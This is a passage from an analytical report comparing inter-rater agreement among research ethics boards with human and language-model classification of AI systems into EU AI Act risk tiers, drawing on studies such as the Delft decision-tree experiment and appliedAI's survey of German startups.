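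Some of the variation may have come from caution or local policy rather than from different views of the risk. Expedited review is optional, so a board can think a study poses minimal risk and still send it to a full meeting. Only one of Green's sites is recorded as finding the study too dangerous, and some of the 31 that required full review may have agreed with Green about the risk. This explanation fits McWilliams's study less well, because those boards assessed the risk itself differently. It also can't explain the exemptions in Larson's study, because the hospitals that granted them chose less oversight than the investigators thought the rules required.

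The level of review was a poor guide to how long approval took. Relias Media reports that in Larson's study, the median was 30 days for expedited reviews and 25 days for full ones, with individual hospitals taking anywhere from one day to 303. Marjorie Speers, who then directed the body that accredits research protection programs, suggested that a few people with heavy workloads might be doing the expedited reviews, or that a reviewer working alone might be less confident than a full board. Speers thought institutions could reduce differences over exemption and expedited review, because these came from how boards read the regulations rather than from the patients they served.

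### Approvals and requested changes

Boards agree much more often on whether a study can take place than on what level of review it needs. Only one of Green's 43 sites refused, so two sites picked at random would have given the same yes-or-no answer 95% of the time, compared with 56% for the level of review. In another case, all 44 boards that reviewed one trial's protocol approved it. Edwards and colleagues reviewed 26 articles on differences between ethics committees and found only five that reported some committees approving a study that others rejected.

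Boards that approve nearly every study will agree with each other whether or not they can recognize an unacceptable one, so high agreement on approval is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. The 44 approvals of a sound protocol don't show what those boards would have done with a dangerous one.

The boards also attached different conditions to their approval. In Green's study, about three quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission and 15% required three or more. Twenty-three sites insisted on sections of the consent form that did not apply to the study, and five wanted doctors to sign health-privacy authorizations although the researchers were not asking them for health information. Twelve sites requested changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Green's team spent 4,680 staff hours on the approvals.

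The 31 boards McWilliams examined asked for between one and four consent forms for the same study, and ten did not require children's assent. Such differences affect how researchers treat participants even when every board has approved the study.

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions within the context of a multicenter trial* (Silverman et al., 2001) examined the consent forms that 16 boards approved for the same trial, which tested two ways to set ventilators for patients with acute lung injury. All 16 boards approved the trial, but one waived informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone and three allowed the researchers to enrol prisoners. Thirteen of the 16 approved forms lacked at least one of the basic elements that federal rules require.

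British evidence on approvals is less reassuring. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* describes a test in which 12 committees reviewed the same application without knowing that anyone would compare their decisions. Three rejected it because it planned to include babies unless their parents opted out. The committees disagreed about consent rather than the size of the risk.

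### A controlled comparison in England

Most comparisons of boards follow a single study, and they are often written by investigators who had trouble getting approval. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making* (Angell, Sutton and colleagues, 2006) avoided both problems. Three committees in the English Midlands reviewed the same 18 applications between February 2004 and February 2005. The applications were selected to cover different types of study and came from both experienced and first-time applicants. For each one, only one committee's decision counted, and the other two received the application among their ordinary work as an unlabelled "dummy". Members had agreed to take part and were not told which applications were dummies, though they might sometimes have guessed.

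A committee could give a favourable opinion, ask for changes or more information before deciding (a provisional opinion), reject the application, or rule that it was outside its remit. All three committees made the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. On six others, two of the three agreed. On the remaining application, one committee rejected it, one gave a provisional opinion and one ruled that it was outside its remit.

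Angell and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.286, after counting the only favourable opinion as provisional. The confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and substantial agreement. They note that the lopsided spread of decisions makes kappa hard to interpret. With the favourable opinion included, about 80% of the decisions were provisional, and the committees matched in 41 of 54 pairs, or 76%. On the same counts, AC1, another agreement coefficient, is about 0.71.

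Six of the applications received at least one rejection, but only one was rejected by all three committees. When each rejection was compared with the other two committees' decisions on the same application, those decisions were also rejections in eight of 18 comparisons (44%). One committee issued five of the nine rejections but was the only one to give a favourable opinion, so it was not simply stricter than the others.

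These were first decisions, and applicants could still respond to a provisional opinion, so final outcomes may have differed less. The decisions also aren't direct evidence about risk tiers, because a committee can reject a low-risk study for bad design. A follow-up, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem* (2007), compared the committees' 54 letters about the 18 applications. Informed consent was the most common problem in the letters, followed by the science and then the care and protection of participants.

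Angell's study covered only 18 applications and three committees, too few to establish how consistent British committees were. The study is useful for its design, which researchers could copy to test how companies classify AI systems. Several classifiers would separately rate a deliberately chosen mix of cases, and the researchers would publish every result in a table. They would have to compare risk tiers rather than approvals, since no authority has to approve a product such as hiring software before it goes on sale in the EU.

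### Evidence since 2020

Researchers have long had a strong interest in how boards differ. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) covered nearly 200 papers on ethics boards, 61 of which examined this variation. But the single-board rule has since cut off much of the American evidence by having one board review a study for all its sites. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (2023) explains that the rule applies even to low-risk studies unless they are exempt.

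One large trial that still went to many boards compared two daily doses of aspirin, 81 and 325 milligrams, in 15,000 patients with heart disease. Aspirin is available without a prescription, and doctors already commonly used both doses. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* (Marquis-Gravel, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) reports that some boards nevertheless rated the trial above minimal risk, because patients who were not already taking aspirin could join. Some sites responded by admitting only patients who were already taking it, and others added a warning about bleeding to the consent form. The paper doesn't give the number of boards on each side, so readers can't calculate how often the boards agreed.

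Ethics board experts also disagreed fundamentally about the risk of research that uses only existing records. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk through software* (2024), they commented on a model application for linking people's records, then saw one another's anonymous comments. One expert thought that some conservative institutions would rate a study of sensitive, identifiable data above minimal risk, while others would consider only how the researchers gathered the data and rate it minimal. Several experts were surprised by how much their colleagues' answers varied. Of the newer examples, this is probably the closest to AI classification, because the possible harm comes from what someone does with information.

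*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval for international multicenter clinical studies in lower and middle-income countries* (2024) covers PARITY, a study that sought approval in several countries. Full board review was necessary at 47 of 62 sites but not at the other 15. Two sites picked at random would have matched 63% of the time, close to the figure for McWilliams's boards two decades earlier. However, national rules differ, so some of those sites may have been correctly applying different rules. The American studies are better evidence of how people interpret the same rules.

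The PARITY figures also show how published comparisons can miss disagreement. Among the sites that joined the study, 82% had boards that would waive consent, compared with 47% of the sites that did not join. Larson's 68 hospitals had likewise all enrolled, so they would not include any hospital whose board refused the study. Single-study comparisons may instead exaggerate disagreement, because investigators usually published them after frustrating experiences, according to Angell and colleagues. Neither bias affects the 2002 survey in the same way, since Shah and colleagues chose the procedures themselves and 84% of the eligible chairs took part.

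The survey is old, and training and guidance may have improved since, but the central test in the federal definition of minimal risk has not changed. Repeating the survey with the same 11 procedures would show whether today's chairs apply that test more consistently.

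## How consistently AI systems have been classified

There is much less research on how consistently people classify AI systems than on ethics boards. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at Delft University of Technology, in which 16 people sorted eight systems into the tiers of the draft AI Act. They agreed about as little as the ethics board chairs whom Shah and colleagues surveyed. Other researchers have counted the systems that a single team could not place in any tier, or compared the tiers that language models assign with those that people choose.

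### The Delft experiment

Hanif and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. Seven of the participants had a legal background and nine a technical one, and half of the group already knew the Act. Each case was a description of about one sentence. Four cases were obvious, because the draft Act dealt with them directly:

- a spam filter (minimal risk);
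- a chatbot that converses with people (limited risk);
- a system that recognizes patients' emotions (high risk);
- remote biometric identification of political protesters (prohibited).

The other four came from articles that had described them as difficult. They were a device that detects when a truck driver is tired and plays a sound to keep the driver going, social robots that record the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment, automatic speech transcription, and software that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend.

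In a video call, each participant first classified four of the eight cases using only the draft Act, then the other four using a decision tree, a sequence of up to 20 questions that leads to a risk tier. The researchers rotated the cases so that eight people judged each case without the tree and the other eight with it.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
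| Alpha, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |

All four alphas are well below 0.67, the minimum that content analysts accept. With the tree, people agreed more on the obvious cases but less on the hard ones, where their agreement was little better than chance.

The rise in accuracy is only two more correct answers, 23 out of 32 with the tree against 21 out of 32. Hanif and colleagues note that accuracy rose more among participants with a legal background (7.1 percentage points) than among the others (5.6 points), but each rise amounts to one more correct answer.

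*Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports which tiers the participants confused with each other. Readers can use those figures and the alphas to calculate how many of the 28 pairs among the eight participants agreed on each obvious case.

| Obvious case | Correct without tree | Correct with tree | Agreeing pairs without tree | Agreeing pairs with tree |
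|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Spam filter | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Patients' emotions | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 8 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Protesters | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 28 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Total | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 | 55 of 112 | 66 of 112 |

The whole increase in agreement came from the chatbot case. On the other three cases combined, 46 of 84 pairs agreed without the tree and 45 agreed with it.

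The tree improved accuracy only for the lower tiers. Correct answers rose from 9 to 13 out of 16 on the chatbot and the spam filter, but fell from 12 to 10 out of 16 on the two systems that the Act bans or regulates heavily. Of the eight people who used the tree to classify the emotion recognition system, three chose high risk and four chose limited risk. A company that followed the most common answer would have skipped the high-risk duties. Agreement on this system rose slightly as accuracy fell, because more people chose the same wrong tier.

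### How a decision tree can lower agreement

The tree was meant to make classifications more consistent, but it made them less consistent for the autism robots. Without it, most participants called the robots high-risk. They reasoned that autistic children are a vulnerable group who need more protection than transparency duties alone, but that a ban would go too far because the robots were meant to help the children.

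The first question in the tree was whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights or the values of the European Union. People who answered yes went on to the questions about prohibited practices, where many classified the system as prohibited because the children were vulnerable. People who answered no skipped to a question about whether the system interacts with people, which led them to limited risk. Most answers therefore ended up in the prohibited or limited tier, rather than in the tier between them, which most people had chosen without help.

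Participants who read the Act itself could weigh the arguments for and against before choosing a tier, and many chose one in the middle. Participants using the decision tree had to answer the broadest and vaguest question first, with a yes or a no. The two answers led to different branches, so a small disagreement about what counts as "significant" harm produced classifications two tiers apart.

The tree had the opposite effect with the chatbot. Before using it, participants without legal training had interpreted words such as "interaction" in several ways and had chosen anything from limited risk to a ban. Nearly everyone who used the tree agreed that a chatbot would not seriously harm fundamental rights and that it interacts with people, which was enough to reach the right tier. A tree can take people straight to the relevant rule when the difficulty is finding it, as it was here, but is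 less useful when they disagree about what the rule means.

A long decision tree also gives people more chances to disagree. If 95% of people would give the same answer to each yes-or-no question, two people chosen at random will agree on any one question 90.5% of the time, but on all of five questions only 61% of the time. Agreement on tiers should be higher than that, because some of the differing paths will lead to the same tier. Even so, adding questions helps only if each one is easier to answer consistently than the judgment it replaces.

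The fall in agreement on hard cases came mostly from the robots. According to Hanif, agreement on the truck device and the reoffending software was about the same with and without the tree. On speech transcription, the participants with legal training agreed more when they used the tree. A majority can also be wrong. Most participants would have banned the reoffending software, but the article that supplied the case put it in the high-risk tier.

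### What 16 people can establish

The experiment is too small to show whether the tree works. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on obvious cases would run from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 29. Each person gave several answers, so the answers were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably greater. Each alpha is based on only four cases, and a different chatbot question or robot could have changed it a lot.

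Every participant also used the tree second, after classifying four systems, so some of the improvement on obvious cases may have come from practice. Hanif and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as a possible effect of the order in which people saw the cases. To separate the effect of the tree from that of practice, half the participants would have had to use the tree first.

All 16 participants said the tree was helpful, partly for the structure it gave to a long legal text. It saved time for those who did not know the Act, but those who did took longer with it than when they relied on their own reading. Participants could not see each other's answers, so they could not know that the tree had made them less consistent on the hard cases. An organization that judges a classification tool by asking users whether they like it would miss the same problem.

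### Five experts and two systems

A newer study, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, November 2026), found the same contrast between a clear case and a doubtful one. It tested TERE4AI, an open-source tool that determines a system's tier from its public documentation. A language model extracts facts from the documents, a person can correct them, and a fixed set of rules then turns the facts into a tier. The researchers ran the tool on two real systems and asked five AI ethics experts for their own reading of each.

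The first system ranks job applicants' CVs. TERE4AI and all five experts classified it as high-risk. The second marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. TERE4AI also classified it as high-risk, on the grounds that it sorts people into categories by their physical traits. Three experts classified it as high-risk, one as prohibited, and one could not tell. Only three of the ten pairs of experts therefore agreed on the scan software, compared with all ten on the hiring tool.

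The researchers had chosen the scan software because the fact that decided its tier was open to dispute. Two of the experts, including one who had called the software high-risk, said the documentation alone did not support the rule TERE4AI had applied. Of the 44 facts its rules can use, TERE4AI had found values for only five for the scan software and six for the hiring tool.

The experts saw the tool's output before giving their own readings, which probably biased them toward "high-risk" in both cases. Their unanimous verdict on the hiring software is therefore weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be, though it is unsurprising because hiring software is on the Act's list. Their split over the scan software is more informative because they disagreed despite that bias. None of the five was a lawyer, and with only two systems the study can illustrate disagreement but not measure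 how common it is.

### Systems that one team could not classify

Some systems are hard to classify even when only one group is assessing them. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023), Liebl and Klein tried to classify 106 systems that companies use in functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. Both worked at appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. They relied mainly on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

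Of the 106 AI systems in the sample, 19 (18%) were judged high-risk and 44 (42%) low-risk. One, an airport security system with face recognition, was possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) had no clear tier, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

The share of unclear systems varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. A company selling fraud detection might therefore have had more trouble finding its tier under the draft than one selling recruitment software.

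Only one team classified the systems, so the unclear results show where classifiers could disagree, not that they did. Liebl and Klein expected companies to treat unclear systems as high-risk to be safe, but their discussions with the EU institutions suggested that most of these systems could belong in the lower tier. If one classifier had put all 42 unclear systems in the high-risk tier and another had put them all in the low-risk tier, the two would have agreed on only 64 of the 106 systems (60%), with a kappa of 0.29. Real classifiers would presumably each split the unclear systems between the two tiers, and so agree more often.

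The 40% figure also depends on how much the team knew. Liebl and Klein worked from short public descriptions and say more detail might have settled some of the unclear cases. A company classifying its own product would have that detail.

### The study of 628 German startups

Klein also co-wrote a much larger study in 2026, after the Act had become law. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. Five language models proposed a tier for each use, and human reviewers checked the results. Each startup then received the tier of its riskiest use.

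The team could not classify 69 of the startups (11%), because the public descriptions were incomplete or the tier depended on how customers would use the product. Of the other 559, 142 were high-risk (25.4%), 147 had only transparency duties (26.3%), 270 were low-risk (48.3%) and none was prohibited.

The share of cases rated unclear fell from 40% in 2023 to 11% in 2026, but the two studies differ too much to show that the law has become clearer. The first covered tools for companies' internal functions under a draft of the law, and the second covered startups' products under the final text. The teams may also have had different thresholds for calling a case unclear.

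appliedAI Institute for Europe compares the 25.4% with the European Commission's forecast, made in 2021, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. It concludes that the forecast does not hold for German startups. However, the Commission's figure refers to applications, whereas the study counts startups, which had about four uses each. A startup with three low-risk uses and one high-risk use counts as high-risk. If high-risk uses were scattered at random, about 7% of uses would be enough to make a quarter of the startups high-risk, and 7% is within the forecast. In practice high-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, such as makers of medical software, so the share of uses is likely to be higher than 7%.

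The reviewers also did not consider whether any system qualified for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers listed systems that pose no significant risk. Some of the 142 might leave the high-risk tier under that exemption. The study is good evidence that many German startups need to check carefully which tier their systems fall in, but weaker evidence that the Commission's forecast was wrong.

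### Five models and two reviewers

The startup study also measures how well language models and people agree. The five models were ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinker and Mistral Large. Each received the same product description and the same instructions, which appliedAI's lawyers and AI specialists had written. The tier with the most votes won, and ties went to the lower tier. The table compares the result of the vote with the two human reviewers' final label.

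| Final human label | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties | Models voted low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups (89.6%), which gives a kappa of 0.84, far higher than in any of the studies where people judged cases separately. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models had put a low-risk startup in the high-risk tier. Relying on the models' vote alone would have raised the number of high-risk startups from 142 to 197.

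The reviewers saw the models' label before they chose their own. Each reviewer checked the label separately, and if both accepted it, it became final. If either objected, they discussed the case and picked the tier that seemed most reasonable. People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, especially when the case is doubtful and there are hundreds more to check. The 89.6% therefore measures how often the reviewers kept the models' label. They might have matched the models much less often if they had classified the startups without seeing the label.

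Two other choices probably raised the figure. During development, the team looked for kinds of use that the models often got wrong and rewrote the instructions to correct those errors, so the instructions were partly fitted to the startups in the test. The 559 also exclude the 69 startups that nobody could place, on which people and models would likely have differed most.

The reviewers moved 57 of the 58 labels they changed to a lower tier, and they never moved a startup up into the high-risk tier. The models may have found every high-risk startup, or the reviewers may have checked high-risk labels more closely, since these have expensive consequences, and missed mistaken low-risk ones. A blind check of a few dozen startups that the models had labeled low-risk would have helped to decide between these explanations.

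### Tests of language models on their own

Other researchers have tested language models against an answer key. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (March 2026), Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues had one language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each intended to fit a particular tier. They then asked a second, smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, to classify the descriptions with the help of relevant articles from the Act. For each tier in the table, precision is the share of the systems the model put there that belonged there, and recall is the share of the tier's systems that the model correctly identified. The F1 score combines the two.

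| Tier | Systems | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the two upper tiers but correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. It put most of the others in the limited tier. Like the five models in the startup study, it tended to overstate the risk. A company that mistook minimal risk for limited risk would take some unnecessary transparency measures, a much less serious error than missing the high-risk duties.

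The benchmark's weak point is its answer key. Davvetas and colleagues treated the tier they had asked the first model to write for as the correct one, and they say legal experts still need to validate the results. They found doubtful cases themselves, such as a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which could be high-risk or prohibited. They also based the limited tier partly on Article 10, although that article sets data requirements for high-risk systems. The descriptions of prohibited systems sometimes repeat the Act's vocabulary, such as "subliminal", which makes them easier to recognize than a real company's account of its product would be.

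Results on bans were less encouraging in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), which compared four models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on a dataset of real-world compliance cases. The best model scored below 80% on the chapter of the Act that covers prohibited practices. This score is the average of the F1 scores for "permitted" and "prohibited". The cases and the task differed from those behind the 0.87 in the earlier table, so the gap between the two results could come from the cases as easily as from the models.

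All of these models are small or more than a year old, and the strongest models available in late 2026 would probably do better. TERE4AI used one of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, to extract facts, but only for two systems. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) used 110 questions about the Act to test five specialized products and general-purpose assistants built on GPT-5.5. Some of the questions concern classification. In one, a contractor adapts an AI system for a region's gas supply, and the assistant must identify the provisions that decide the system's tier and the contractor's role. Only two of the five specialized products consistently did better than the general-purpose assistants. The test measures knowledge of the law, though, and an assistant that can name the right article might still apply it to a product inconsistently.

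Virgolin and colleagues also included a harder version, in which a simulated user says the answer may contain made-up information and asks the assistant to think again. Only the second answer counts. A similar test would be useful for risk tiers, because an employee who dislikes a high-risk result can easily tell the assistant to reconsider.

### Repeated runs of one model

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a company that asks twice might get two different tiers for one product. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues did not repeat their runs of TERE4AI, and they list this as a limitation.

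Research on a different task suggests how much classifications might vary between models and between runs of the same model. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four language models rated how safely chatbots had responded to users who might be suicidal. Each model's ratings were highly consistent across five runs on the same conversations, with alphas from 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 to 0.98 for GPT-4o. Agreement between the four models was lower, at 0.78. If the same pattern holds for risk tiers, a company's choice of model would affect the assigned tier more than rerunning the same model would.

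Models can also agree with each other more than people do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three recent models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on 392 conversations that might contain harmful requests. The models had the same detailed definitions, and they were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories of harm. This was partly because the people tended to assign each conversation to one category even when several applied, while the models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category. Asking a separate question about each of the AI Act's overlapping tiers could remove the same kind of disagreement.

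Two companies using the same model could reach different tiers even if agreement between runs were high. Repeated runs use the same description of the system, but each company would write its own. One might describe a product as "ranking applicants" and the other as "organizing applications".

### Comparison with ethics boards

The table lists the AI studies alongside the two ethics board studies that covered more than one case, Shah's survey of American chairs and Angell's comparison of three English committees. Both of Angell's figures count the one favourable opinion as provisional. This makes one of the seven split applications unanimous, so the committees agree in 41 of 54 pairs.

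| Study | Classifiers | Cases | Pairs that agree | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's survey | 188 board chairs | 11 medical procedures | 51% | 0.23 |
| Angell's comparison | 3 committees | 18 applications | 76% | 0.29 |
| Delft, obvious cases, no tree | 8 people per case | 4 AI systems | 49% | 0.32 |
| Delft, obvious cases, tree | 8 people per case | 4 AI systems | 59% | 0.44 |
| Delft, hard cases, no tree | 8 people per case | 4 AI systems | Not reported | 0.23 |
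| Delft, hard cases, tree | 8 people per case | 4 AI systems | Not reported | 0.09 |
| TERE4AI | 5 experts | 2 AI systems | 65% | Too few cases |

The figures fall in a similar range partly by chance. The 0.23 for the chairs and the 0.23 for the hard AI cases come from samples with almost nothing in common, and either number would change with a different choice of cases.

The options also differed between studies. The chairs chose among three levels that cannot overlap, whereas the Delft participants had to choose one of four tiers even though some systems belong in two. Hanif and colleagues themselves list the autism robots as "high or limited" risk. Having to pick one tier makes agreement on AI systems look somewhat worse than it is. Angell's committees were deciding whether to approve a study, not choosing a risk tier.

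Inexperience probably lowered the Delft figures as well. Most of the chairs were long-serving board members, while half of the Delft participants had not known the AI Act beforehand. The Delft participants, the TERE4AI experts and the chairs who answered the survey also all worked alone. A real ethics board discusses each study, and a company can bring its lawyers and engineers together before it chooses a tier. Discussion might remove careless mistakes, although Angell's committees discussed their applications and still disagreed on seven of the 18. The participants in these AI studies also had no product of their own at stake, unlike practitioners who classify their own systems with the kind of questionnaire that *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes.

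The most important difference is that ethics boards apply an open standard, minimal risk, while the AI Act's high-risk tier relies largely on a list of uses whose risks EU lawmakers weighed in advance. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the Commission must assess the risk of any new use before adding it to the list. Someone classifying a hiring tool does not have to judge how dangerous hiring tools are. Agreement on AI systems should therefore be higher than agreement on medical studies, at least for uses that are plainly on the list.

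All five experts put the CV-ranking tool in the high-risk tier, and Liebl and Klein found a clear tier for nine of ten systems in human resources. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) examined a related task, in which four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Agreement was highest for duties to produce documents, which are easy to identify, and lowest where raters had to judge whether a requirement dealt with a risk specific to AI.

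But a list helps only people who know what is on it and how to read it. Half of the Delft participants who worked without the tree missed the right tier for the emotion recognition system, although the draft Act covered it. Much of the Act also depends on judgment. Companies must decide whether a system causes "significant harm", exploits a vulnerable group or poses too little risk to count as high-risk. These decisions are like deciding whether a system poses "minimal risk", and there is no good reason to expect companies to make them more consistently than ethics boards do.

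## Missing facts and unclear legal terms

Two people can classify the same AI system differently because they know different facts about it or because they read the rule differently. Suppose they disagree about a tool that plans work shifts. If only one of them knows that it uses punctuality records, they can settle the disagreement by checking its data. If both know this but disagree about whether punctuality is a "personal trait" under the rule, more information about the tool won't help.

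### Details that change the tier

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German startups gives two examples of products whose tier depends on how customers use them. Predictive maintenance software, which estimates when equipment will need repair, may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in critical infrastructure. Shift-planning software changes tier if it uses employees' characteristics. A short product description could easily leave out where the software is used or whether it uses those characteristics.

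The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains many more such pairs. The guidelines are meant to help companies and regulators apply the high-risk rules. In each row below, the two versions could share a name and most of their code.

| Product | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shift planner | Assigns work by stated availability or required licences | Ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and declined shifts |
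| Parcel tracking | Alerts only the employee in charge of the parcel | Also assesses that employee's performance |
| Traffic software | Gives analysts insights into traffic flow | Adjusts the traffic lights |
| Credit scoring | Assesses companies from their accounts | Also assesses individuals' finances |

Both versions of the shift planner produce a rota, so a classifier who saw only a demonstration could not tell them apart. A software update that added a reliability score would change the tier without changing what the manager sees. Even a classifier who knows that the planner uses no personal traits may not be able to assign a tier. The European Commission counts working-time arrangements among the basic terms of a job, and treats a significant change to someone's regular hours as a decision about those terms. A planner that makes such changes could therefore be high-risk whatever data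 it uses, though one that only sets lunch breaks within a shift would not be.

The risk tier of an AI system used in infrastructure can depend on the operator's legal status, which the operator doesn't have to disclose to its supplier. The Commission reads the Act as classing safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and digital networks as high-risk only when a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. An AI pressure sensor for drinking-water pipes could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The Commission suggests that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that critical operators can demand compliance in their contracts without giving the reason. Two suppliers of identical sensors could reasonably make different choices.

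Under the product safety route, the European Commission treats checking for worn parts as a safety function if a missed repair could injure someone or damage property, so factory maintenance software isn't automatically low-risk. Two products sold as "predictive maintenance" could differ on this point. Software that checks the brakes on an industrial press probably has a safety function, while software that predicts when a conveyor motor will fail, so that the factory can avoid lost production, probably doesn't.

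Missing facts can cause disagreement even when everyone reads the same description, because readers fill the gaps with their own assumptions. The Delft participants had about one sentence on each system. One person might have imagined the autism robots recording children for a therapist's private notes, while another imagined a permanent file. An experiment could separate missing facts from unclear terms by giving half the participants a short description and the other half the full documentation. If agreement were much higher in the second group, the remedy would be better information. Any remaining disagreement would be about the rule or how serious the harm was.

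### Systems with many purposes

Under the AI Act, a system's tier depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. This works well for software with one use, such as scoring loan applications. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which can also rank CVs, mark exams and write poems, because the provider may not have had any of these uses in mind.

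Classifiers could disagree about whether an assistant is high-risk if its provider offered it for everything but never mentioned a high-risk use. The European Commission mostly favors classifying it as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

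A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude high-risk uses. Suppose a provider's terms forbid using its assistant for recruitment, while its website shows a recruiter using the assistant to shortlist candidates. People who read only the terms would disagree with people who saw only the website about whether hiring was part of the intended purpose. Under the draft, the intended purpose depends on the provider's overall presentation, so the assistant would be high-risk. This settles the obvious contradictions, but people will still disagree about milder ones, such as whether a single customer story about hiring, on a website with hundreds of other pages, counts as promoting that use.

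The emphasis on foreseeable uses also blurs the Act's distinction between intended use and misuse. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, so possible misuse should not determine the tier. For a capable language model, however, nearly every use on the high-risk list is feasible and foreseeable. Whether a recruiter's use of the model counts as intended use or misuse depends on how clearly the provider ruled it out. Two providers could sell the same model with different documentation and correctly reach different tiers, which gives providers a reason to word the intended purpose carefully.

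### Practitioners classifying their own systems

In *Self-Service or Not?*, researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich studied how 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff in several sectors applied these rules themselves. The researchers built a web tool that takes users through a series of questions about whether the Act applies, whether the system is meant for a banned practice, whether it falls under either high-risk route, whether an exemption applies and whether there are transparency duties. Two legal experts checked the tool's logic. Unlike the Delft participants, users could get both high-risk and limited-risk duties for one system.

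Eleven employees tried an early version on systems from their own work while at least two researchers watched by video call. The systems included software that controls heating and ventilation in buildings, a chatbot for cybersecurity questions, and video analysis that looks for fights on trains. Some users had trouble deciding even whether their product was an "AI system", as well as what counts as "direct interaction" with a person or as synthetic content.

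The term "safety component" caused particular difficulty. The Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. EU machinery law defines it differently, so an engineer used to that definition may apply it here and get the wrong tier without noticing. The Act's definition is also hard to apply. For example, software that spots fights on trains is meant to protect passengers, but it plays no part in driving or stopping the train, so a reasonable engineer could argue that it isn't a safety component.

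The other major obstacle was the question about third-party conformity assessment. To answer it, users had to know which of about 20 EU product laws covered their system and whether that law required an outside body to check the product. This was especially hard for people whose systems had several uses, or uses that were still changing. The researchers concluded that the question demands far more legal knowledge than most practitioners can be expected to have.

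Several users misjudged whether the banned practices applied because they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for. For example, a person classifying a writing assistant might report that it manipulates people because a fraudster could use it to write scam emails. The researchers attributed the error partly to the wording of Article 5, which focuses on actions and their consequences, while the high-risk rules focus on the system. This mistake moves systems into a stricter tier, whereas using a machinery definition without noticing could move them into a stricter or a looser one.

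After these sessions, the researchers sent the participants a list of statements to check their findings, and ten replied. Half agreed that they felt confident using the tool without help. Only 25% agreed that the wording of the questions made them hard to answer. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers sometimes explained the questions during the calls.

Another 67 employees then took a short tutorial and used a revised version on their own. Twenty-one of them (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about product laws and third-party assessment, which supports what the researchers saw in the observed sessions.

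The tool recorded which kinds of help these users opened. Definitions and worked examples were the most popular, while links to the text of the Act were the least useful. Only six of the 67 users opened an expert's contact details, yet expert help received the highest typical rating in the questionnaire. Opinions on it were divided, and the researchers think people value an expert highly if they need one but see little value in one otherwise.

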